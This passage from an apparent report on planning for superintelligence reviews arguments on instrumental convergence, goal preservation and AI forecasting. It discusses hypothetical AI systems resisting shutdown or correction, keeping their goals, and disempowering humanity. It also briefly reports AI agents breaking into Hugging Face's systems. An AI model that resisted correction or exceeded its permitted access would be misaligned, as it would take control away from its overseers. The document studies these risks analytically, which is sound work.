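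The track hypothesis also assumes that one agent ends up in control. In the competitive world that Hanson describes, agents that put everything into growth will tend to outgrow agents that spend part of their resources on what their makers cared about. Selection would then determine which values prevail, regardless of what anyone had chosen. Someone who doesn't know whether power will end up concentrated or dispersed can therefore use Bostrom's prediction only for the first case and Hanson's only for the second.

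Not everyone wants a particular end state. If people who want future generations to decide for themselves won, a forecaster could predict very little.

### Means to almost any goal

The best-known inference about superintelligence is that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, whoever builds them. Steve Omohundro argued this in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), as did Bostrom in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). Bostrom's list of means included surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring more resources.

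Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can infer a superintelligence's goals from its intelligence. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. The same applies to a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of π. A superintelligence will therefore probably resist being switched off, whatever its final goal. Unlike predictions made under Vingean uncertainty, this one doesn't require an observer to know the agent's goal.

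The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to what an agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try, because he doesn't want the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad adds that money would help him too, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He separates three claims:

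- Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the third supports a prediction of catastrophe, and most of the familiar examples support only the first.

### What rationality alone implies

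Gallow examines how much an observer can infer about a superintelligence by knowing only that it is rational. He imagines an agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. The observer treats these numbers as random draws that favor no outcome in advance. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If her only options are to seize a power station or leave it alone, the observer should give even odds that she seizes it.

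With more options, some biases appear, including one toward acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result has whatever value Sia happens to assign to that result. An act with four equally likely results has the average of four randomly drawn values, which tends to be less extreme. If the draws come from a bell curve, the standard deviation of the uncertain act's value is half that of the certain act's. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst option available.

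Another bias is toward keeping choices open. Suppose each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be her favorite, she will pass up the first one four times out of five. A third bias is toward keeping her desires. Suppose she could choose either *a* or *b* with her present desires, but changing them would make her choose *a*. There are three results: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

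Gallow found no general bias toward resources, technology or even survival. In his example, a game of Russian roulette, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or pull the trigger, with one chance in six of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. A Sia with random desires is much more likely to start by pulling the trigger, because that leads to more possible choices. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome. To learn more, he argues, researchers will have to study what desires real AI systems are likely to have.

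*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the thesis against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. In Tarsney's model, an agent's goals concern only final outcomes, and different routes can lead to the same outcome. An agent that can reach more outcomes can then never do worse, whatever it wants. Gallow lets Sia care about the route as well, so she may dislike seizing a power station as strongly as she wants anything else. Much of the disagreement is about whether the goals of real AI systems mostly concern results or also concern conduct. Developers partly determine this, since they can try to train systems to avoid certain conduct whatever the result.

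Tarsney finds that, even in his own model, power is often a poor guide to what an agent will do. If one option leads to either *a* or *b* and another leads to either *c* or *d*, which one gives more power depends on what the agent wants. The comparison is easier when one option gives near-absolute power. If there are ten possible outcomes and one option keeps nine of them available, about nine in ten agents with random goals will have their favorite outcome among those nine.

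Instrumental convergence predicts least about agents that have modest opportunities and can be observed safely, and most about agents that could take over. Modest behavior by today's systems is therefore weak evidence against the thesis. The thesis is also hard to test for the same reason, and a critic can fairly ask what observation would count against it before an agent took over.

### Whether a superintelligence would keep its goals

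Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to keep its goal because giving it up makes the agent less likely to achieve it. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. But an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal while it has that goal.

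A defender can reply that the agent decides whether to change its goal while it still has the old one. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines an AI that wants paperclips and wonders whether it should care about ecosystems instead. The AI can only judge the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and by that standard switching will usually look like a mistake.

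This reply works for an agent that ranks possible futures by its present goal, which is how most of this literature defines an agent. Southan, Ward and Semler may be right that rationality doesn't oblige every agent to work that way. There are exceptions even for agents that do. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI offers a paperclip maximizer a mountain of paperclips if it adopts a new goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses. The maximizer accepts because that leads to more paperclips.

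Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligence would escape human control requires general intelligence, like a human's but greater. The orthogonality thesis requires only *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If both claims are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis, because humans can reflect on and revise their goals, and a superintelligence should be able to as well. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how a system confined to its task, such as a chess program that represents only the board, could become dangerous.

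Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a superintelligent Go program. People who worry about such a program say it could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström answers that a Go-playing program could consider the idea that something matters more than winning at Go and reject it. Intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs, and if "matters more" means "does more for my goal", then it is false for this program that anything matters more than winning. He thinks the whole argument needs only one kind of intelligence, the ability to reach a goal, because a system good enough at that would look beyond the board whenever doing so helped it win.

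That seems right about the program's reasoning, unless some things matter objectively, whatever anyone's goals are, a possibility Häggström leaves open. Even if some things do, knowing the moral truth would have to motivate the program, and philosophers have disputed since Hume and Kant whether such knowledge motivates. The truth would also have to be good for humans, and Müller and Cannon mention, without advocating it, that a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction was ethically best. Their objection weakens the prediction that a superintelligence will keep a harmful goal, but it is not a good reason to expect a harmless one.

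Thorstad's objection depends less on definitions. He grants that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, meaning that their goals will differ from what people want. But a system that cares slightly too much about green tea is misaligned and poses no threat. Catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values something else so highly that it outweighs the loss. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that capable systems understand instructions too well to make the errors that simple ones make.

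But a system can describe good conduct without following it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 could presumably have explained why people shouldn't do that. The attack was far from an attempt to take control of humanity, so it doesn't establish the strong claim that Thorstad disputes. But his reassurance depends on systems that understand good conduct also following it, and the attack is evidence about whether they do.

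### Whether to fund safety research in advance

Suppose a government has to decide whether to fund AI safety research before superintelligence exists. This is research on how to give AI systems the intended goals and keep them under control. The four inferences are relevant to this decision in different ways.

| Inference | Bearing on the decision | Further premise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and computational bounds | Almost none, though they leave dangerous systems possible and suggest a few safeguards that cleverness alone can't defeat | Someone is likely to build a dangerous system |
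| Competition | Favors research that makes safety cheap, more than research that slows developers down | Developers would adopt a cheap safeguard |
| Makers' values | Favors research, because the values installed at the start determine the outcome | Research makes it more likely that the right values go in |
| Instrumental convergence | Favors doing the research early, because a system with the wrong goal may resist correction | The system would be powerful enough to resist |

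Gallow's results support early research more than his conclusion suggests. He found that a superintelligence with random goals has no general tendency to acquire resources, the tendency that would make it a danger to everyone. But he did find that it tends to keep its goals, at least in simple decisions. If that carries over to real systems, anyone who waits to see what a superintelligence wants before learning how to change it may have waited too long. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute that rationality requires goal preservation, but planners don't need to settle that question, because even a fair chance that the system would resist being changed makes early research more valuable.

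None of this shows that the research would work. In the example from the start of this report, preparation was worth its cost if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. That reduction can be written as

d = p × s

where *p* is the probability of such a catastrophe without the research, and *s* is the share of that probability the research would remove. If *p* is 10 per cent, the research has to remove more than 5 per cent of the risk. If *p* is 1 per cent, it has to remove more than half.

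The arguments about values and convergence bear on *p*, and critics such as Thorstad give reasons to lower it. Müller and Cannon think the standard argument for existential risk is unsound, but they still consider the risk worth investigating because they could be wrong and so much is at stake. None of the inferences in the table helps estimate *s*, so evidence about it has to come from the research itself, for example from tests of whether methods that correct the goals of small systems still work on larger ones.

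The track hypothesis also complicates the choice of what to fund. A reliable method for giving a superintelligence exactly the values its makers intend would prevent accidents, but it would work just as well for makers with bad intentions. A government that expected such people to build a superintelligence first would have less reason to fund that method and more reason to fund research on detecting or stopping them.

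## How well forecasts of AI and technology have done

If a superintelligence would probably resist correction, that is a reason to start safety research early, but a government needs forecasts to decide how early. Past forecasts are the best evidence of how far ahead people can predict. Some give a date for a development, while others describe what machines will be able to do or how society will change as a result. Their accuracy has been so uneven that a good record on one of these subjects is weak evidence about the others.

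### Vinge's own forecasts

In 1993, Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, based on decades of steady improvement in computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave a specific range, from 2005 to 2030. Thirty years passed in March 2023 without such an intelligence, but the range is still open. In November 2026, some of the forecasters who expect the fastest progress thought AI would overtake the best human researchers in 2027, so Vinge may turn out to be right. I. J. Good's earlier forecast, for the twentieth century, was wrong.

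Vinge did less well on how the singularity would happen. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence, through better links between people and computers, would be a much easier route than building AI. Since then, AI systems trained on data have advanced much faster than devices that connect computers to brains. But a programmer with an AI assistant counts as amplified in Vinge's sense, so his forecast wasn't clearly wrong. He also called the power of the internet "vastly underestimated" in the year the first popular web browser appeared.

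His social forecasts are harder to grade. He expected "true technological unemployment" as the singularity approached, with automation taking over higher and higher levels of work. Most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs. Even in software, one of the fields where AI has advanced most, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were still trying to predict in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) when the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. But Vinge gave no separate date for mass unemployment, so this forecast will be wrong only if the singularity comes first.

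He also expected ideas to spread ever faster, until even the most radical ones quickly became commonplace. Nobody can check this without agreeing on what counts as radical, quick or commonplace. The idea of a singularity has become more familiar, and the chief executive of OpenAI now uses its vocabulary, but that took about thirty years.

In notes for a talk at a computing conference, Vinge (2005) advised his audience, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", though his own 1993 forecast of when the singularity would arrive was a trend extrapolation.

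### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed 95 predictions made since 1950 of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. By that rule, Vinge's forecast is 2017, 24 years after he made it. That is typical, as 34 of the 95 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years away.

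That is a bad sign, because the predictions come from different decades. A prediction of "twenty years" made in 1965 and the same prediction made in 1995 can't both be right. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and their time horizons were about as long as those of the predictions that were still open. The data don't support the popular explanation that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and the predicted date fell within five years of the expected death in only 12 of them.

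Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. One column marked predictions that rested on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, and they had apparently read it as a list of experts. Several people, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them. Researchers working specifically on general AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54 per cent of their predictions, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers. The groups did differ, though this doesn't show which was more accurate. The finding that predicted dates vary widely still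 holds, because it doesn't depend on the grouping.

Even without data on past forecasts, one could also expect predicted dates for AI to be poor. Experts tend to judge well when they find out quickly whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years may wait twenty years to find out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that needs only effort and money from work that needs a new insight. Managers can often estimate how long the first kind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Many forecasters have argued that AI will arrive when computers become as powerful as brains, without showing that building AI on such computers would require no new insight.

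### Forecasts that nobody can score

Muehlhauser (2019) searched for old forecasts about other technologies, on behalf of Open Philanthropy, to learn how reliable long-range forecasting is in general. He reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he could learn very little from them.

Some forecasts are easy to check. In 1980, forecasters expected a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and it was about 6.2 billion. In 1972, forecasters expected carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached about 370. A 1964 forecast that automation would have produced "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check. Deep Blue might count, since it had beaten the world chess champion by then, but one could also argue that no machine in 2000 came close.

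Even the precise forecasts seldom came with probabilities. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time has done well if they were 50 per cent confident of each one, but poorly if they were 90 per cent confident. Most studies also did not compare the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the previous trend, so nobody can tell whether the correct ones were difficult. Many forecasters had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their forecasts.

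The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts for the year ahead, made from 2018 to 2025, and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most forecasters are less open about their results, but the count doesn't show how hard the questions were, and accuracy over one year is weak evidence of accuracy over ten.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

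The best long-range test so far concerns politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report how accurate the forecasts were about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change.

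They used the Brier score, (f − x)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table gives average scores, including those of two simple rules for comparison.

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear weapons, 5 years | Nuclear weapons, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
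|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Always give the true rate of change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The last rule requires knowing how many changes would happen, which nobody knew at the time, so beating it takes some skill. The nuclear specialists beat it easily over 25 years. On average, they gave a probability of 72 per cent to the changes that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

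The border specialists did no better than anyone else, and as the time horizon lengthened, error grew about two and a half times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. So studying a subject may or may not help people predict it, even when the questions look similarly difficult.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and that forecasters had about a minute for each country. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the period was fairly calm. They think the results refute the view that long-range political forecasting is always hopeless, but don't show much more than that. AI changes quickly, so errors in forecasting it would probably grow faster than those in the study.

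### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years with numbers that others could check. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. These claims are consistent, because someone can think an event likelier in 2027 than in any other year and still think it will probably come after 2027.

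The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first months of the AI 2027 story with what happened. The group, which includes most of the story's authors, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its market value was several months behind the prediction.

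The story put the takeoff, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, it would come after about 32 to 51 months, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Other reasonable graders could have reached a different figure. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each category first. A plain average of all 15 would have been 75 per cent. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. Grading the forecast of its growth was also a problem, because the graph the group had published contained an error. Progress ran at 66 per cent of the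 pace on that graph, but 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of the model behind it.

The forecast dates then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons since 2024. On 5 November, METR published a report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

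Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, AI was already speeding up its own development by as much as *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. In the grading at the start of the year, this measure had been among those behind the forecast. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given such a researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

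So within a year, the same well-informed people moved their dates by a year or more, largely because of new evidence about one number. That evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report because it considered them proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

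### When the measure stops working

METR measured the pace at Anthropic by scores on well-specified tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such tests exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work, where tasks are messier and success is harder to define. He cites data from inside OpenAI, where the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. But he used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released anything as detailed. Both he and METR could be right, because they described different companies using different measures.

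An accurate trend predicts a date only if the forecaster knows what level it has to reach. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead called it a huge weakness of their method that they didn't know which time horizon would be long enough for AI to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the predicted date forward by more than six months.

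The group has since tried other measures, including how much AI speeds up programmers. It expects time horizons to become harder to measure as AI improves. Measuring longer ones requires finding tasks that take a skilled person weeks or months and paying people to do them.

### From capabilities to consequences

Forecasters sometimes expect too much and sometimes too little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of predictions made at the start of that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents predicted a top score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual best was 81 per cent. But they predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

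Forecasters have also overestimated how far ahead the leading developers would be. In *AI 2027*, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders put the real gap between the top American companies at two months at most. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting advantage. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post, marks this prediction wrong because two Chinese models were only about three to six months behind and much cheaper. The post lists his prediction of human-level AI by 2027 as still open.

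These mistakes matter for safety. A leader that is nine months ahead can spend some of that time on testing, but one that is only a few weeks ahead can't do so without losing first place, even if everyone forecast the technology perfectly.

### How many months a forecast covers

Suppose a trend forecast stays reliable for six doublings. By then the quantity has grown 64-fold, and new methods or new bottlenecks have made the old trend a poor guide. The time that the forecast covers is

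reach = number of doublings × doubling time

In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. A forecast that is reliable for six doublings would cover 33 months at the first rate, 24 at the second, and 12 if progress then became twice as fast. It would cover less time because more would happen each month, even though the forecasters were as good as before. A ministry that needs 30 months to recruit and train AI inspectors would have a reliable forecast for the whole period in the first case, but for less than half of it in the last.

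Acceleration within the period shortens the reach further. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after it takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the six doublings take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 18.7 months

Small differences in the estimated growth rate also lead to large differences in the forecast. Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of 4 months, and Lifland estimated 4.5. Over two years, the horizon would grow 64-fold on Kokotajlo's estimate and about 40-fold on Lifland's. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi makes the same point about acceleration, and thinks some people overreacted to METR's report. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

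The figure of six doublings is invented, and measuring reliability in doublings makes sense only when a forecast's errors come from the technology itself. Elections are held on schedule and power stations take years to build, however fast software improves, so forecasts about them may stay reliable as far ahead as before. A ministry could know quite well who will be in office in two years but have very little idea what AI will be able to do by then.

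### Whether the record carries over to a singularity

All of these forecasts come from a world without superintelligence, and the people who did best in it may not be the right people to trust about what follows. In 1997, Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The nuclear specialists said 5 per cent on average and the others 13 per cent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years. Over the two periods that had come due, 10 and 25 years, the specialists would have done worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. The specialists had a good record on ordinary questions and were more confident that nuclear weapons wouldn't be used, but one run of history can't show whether that confidence was justified.

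The same problem affects forecasts of disaster from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the forecasts of specialists with those of "superforecasters", who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither changed the other's mind by much. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take them seriously, but they earned it on questions that resolved soon and mostly had precedents.

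The record still has some value. Tetlock and colleagues point out that giving good forecasters no weight requires certainty that a sudden break has made everything learned from the past useless. Strong unpredictability requires this certainty, and nothing in the record justifies it. But the specialists who foresaw North Korea's test could study several countries that had already built nuclear weapons, while no forecaster has an earlier case of superintelligence to study.

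## Assigning probabilities when some outcomes cannot be listed

Tetlock's forecasters gave probabilities to events he had described, such as a country acquiring nuclear weapons. Someone planning for a singularity may also have to allow for outcomes that nobody has described. The argument that such planning is futile relies on the premise that nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone weigh them. Philosophers and economists have developed several ways to reason from an incomplete list. These methods preserve much of ordinary reasoning, but a decision can still depend on a number that none of them provides.

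### Why the list has to be complete

In standard Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with credences in a set of hypotheses, and the credences add up to 1. When evidence *E* comes in, the new credence in a hypothesis *H* is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(E | H), called the *likelihood*, is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. P(E) is the average of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses, weighted by their credences, so nobody can calculate it without listing them all.

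*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses and thinks them equally likely. If the kitchen takes the required precautions, each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20 per cent. She tests five dishes, and all five test positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen (0.01 to the fifth power) and one in 3,125 for a careless one (0.2 to the fifth power). She should therefore think it about three million times as likely that the kitchen is careless as that it is careful.

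Then it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, in which case they would turn positive whatever she tested. This hypothesis gives her results a probability of 1, which is 3,125 times the probability they have under the careless-kitchen hypothesis. But her credences in the two hypotheses she had listed already added up to 1, which left zero for any other, and updating by Bayes' rule can't raise a credence of zero.

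The inspector would have done better if she had given contaminated strips even a tiny probability. A colleague who had given them one chance in a million beforehand would still favor a careless kitchen by about 160 to 1 after five positive results. But each further positive result is five times as likely with contaminated strips as with a careless kitchen, so after four more he would favor contamination. The inspector could not reach that conclusion by Bayes' rule even after testing a hundred dishes, because she had not thought of contamination.

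The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended giving a probability of zero or one only to logical falsehoods and truths, a policy he called Cromwell's rule. The rule would have protected the inspector if she had thought of contamination and dismissed it. But she can't assign a small probability to a particular hypothesis she has never thought of.

### Adding "something else" to the list

In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem asked whether anyone would dare to claim that particles and waves were the only imaginable hypotheses about light. Quantum theory later described light in a way that fits neither. A physicist could have allowed for this by adding the hypothesis "something else", which philosophers call a *catch-all*. Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, proposed in 1970 that scientists include one whenever they compare theories.

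Shimony advised against assigning a probability to the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree. People usually judge how plausible a new theory is by comparing its content with that of other theories, and the catch-all has no content to compare.

The likelihood of the catch-all is also undefined. The inspector's catch-all includes contaminated strips, which make five positive results certain, and strips that never turn positive, which make them impossible. To average these likelihoods, she would have to list everything in the catch-all and give each item a weight. Without that average, her final credences in the other hypotheses are undetermined too. If she gives the catch-all 10 per cent and divides the rest equally between her two original hypotheses, her final credence in a careless kitchen could be anything from about 0.1 per cent to almost 100 per cent,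 depending on the catch-all's likelihood.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that a catch-all such as "everything else" has a definite meaning for the person who uses it, because it seems to refer to a full set of possibilities that the person doesn't have. They grant, though, that people can have credences in vague propositions. A vague catch-all may be good enough for planning, since a planner can write down a list today and people can check later whether what happened was on it.

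The catch-all does not affect comparisons between listed hypotheses, so a careless kitchen remains about three million times as probable as a careful one. Wenmackers and Romeijn base their *open-minded Bayesianism* on this fact. The inspector usually reasons only about the hypotheses on her list, assuming that one of them is true. When she thinks of a new one, she takes it out of the catch-all, decides what credence it should have had at the start, and applies the old evidence to it. If she gives contaminated strips the same starting credence as a careless kitchen, she ends up 3,125 times as confident in contamination as in a careless kitchen, and if she gives them a hundredth of that credence, she still ends up 31 times as confident.

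Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that this method's conclusions hold only under the assumption that the truth is on the list. A scientist can often work within that limitation, but a planner has to act even if the assumption is false.

Another problem is that people can always invent hypotheses to fit what has already happened, such as "this kitchen infects exactly the first five dishes that anyone tests". Standard Bayesian reasoning guarantees that enough evidence will lead to the true hypothesis if it was on the list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the method loses this guarantee because of such inventions, and restores a version of it by giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old results. Under that rule, the inspector would need fresh evidence of contamination, which she could get by dipping a strip in clean water. Someone who thinks of a new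 way for a superintelligence to cause harm may have no test that is as easy and safe.

The philosopher John Earman worried that each new theory would have to draw its credence from a shrinking catch-all. If the catch-all starts at 0.3 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the fifth one gets less than 0.01. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by not specifying how large the catch-all is. Later theories are then not forced into ever smaller credences, but a planner has no idea how much weight to give the unlisted outcomes.

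### Estimating the chance of a surprise from past surprises

Past observations can sometimes supply a number for the catch-all. In 1953, I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, published a method that he credited to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

P(new kind) ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

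For example, engineers might log 100 failures of an AI system, sort them by cause, and find 20 causes that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will have a new cause is then 20/100, or 20 per cent. This is because 20 of the failures have a cause that doesn't appear among the other 99, so each would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. If the next failure comes from the same source as the first 100, it should have about the same chance of being new to the engineers.

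The engineers can make this estimate without describing the causes they haven't seen, but the answer depends on how finely they sort the causes. If they use broad headings such as "misunderstood the request", perhaps only two headings would appear once, and the estimate would be 2 per cent. Both figures could be right, because a new heading is less likely than a new detailed cause.

The estimate fails if the source changes. Suppose the company replaces the system with a much more capable one. The old log is a sample of the old system's failures, and nothing in the formula connects it to the new system's. Let *q* be the probability that the replacement makes the old log irrelevant, and *n* the chance of a new kind of failure if it does. The overall probability of a new kind is then

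(1 − q) × 0.2 + q × n

If *q* is one half and *n* could be anything from 0 to 1, the result could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. A record of past technological surprises has the same weakness when used as a guide to the singularity, because people produced all of those surprises, whereas superhuman minds would produce many of the later ones. Even if we could reliably estimate how often surprises happen, we still wouldn't know how much harm they will do.

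### Making room for a new possibility

When someone thinks of a new possibility, their credences have to change to make room for it. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Karni and Vierø proposed reducing all the old credences in the same proportion, so that the ratios between them stay fixed.

A planner might give three scenarios for the decade after the first superintelligence credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She then thinks of a fourth and gives it 0.2. The credences of the original three must now add up to 0.8, so she multiplies each by 0.8 and gets 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. If she later learned that the fourth scenario was impossible, ordinary Bayesian updating would restore the original credences. Karni and Vierø's rule reverses that update, which is why it is called reverse Bayesianism.

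They derive the rule from the assumption that discovering a new outcome doesn't change how a person ranks bets that differ only on the old ones. Before the discovery, the planner was indifferent between winning a prize if the first scenario occurs and winning the same prize if either of the other two does, since 0.5 equals 0.3 plus 0.2. She should still be indifferent afterwards, and she is, since 0.4 equals 0.24 plus 0.16.

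The rule gives no reason to assign the fourth scenario 0.2 rather than 0.02. Karni and Vierø admit this, and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify which credences to start with either. That is a fair reply, but a planner who has just heard of a new danger still can't use the rule to decide how seriously to take it.

### When the ratios should change

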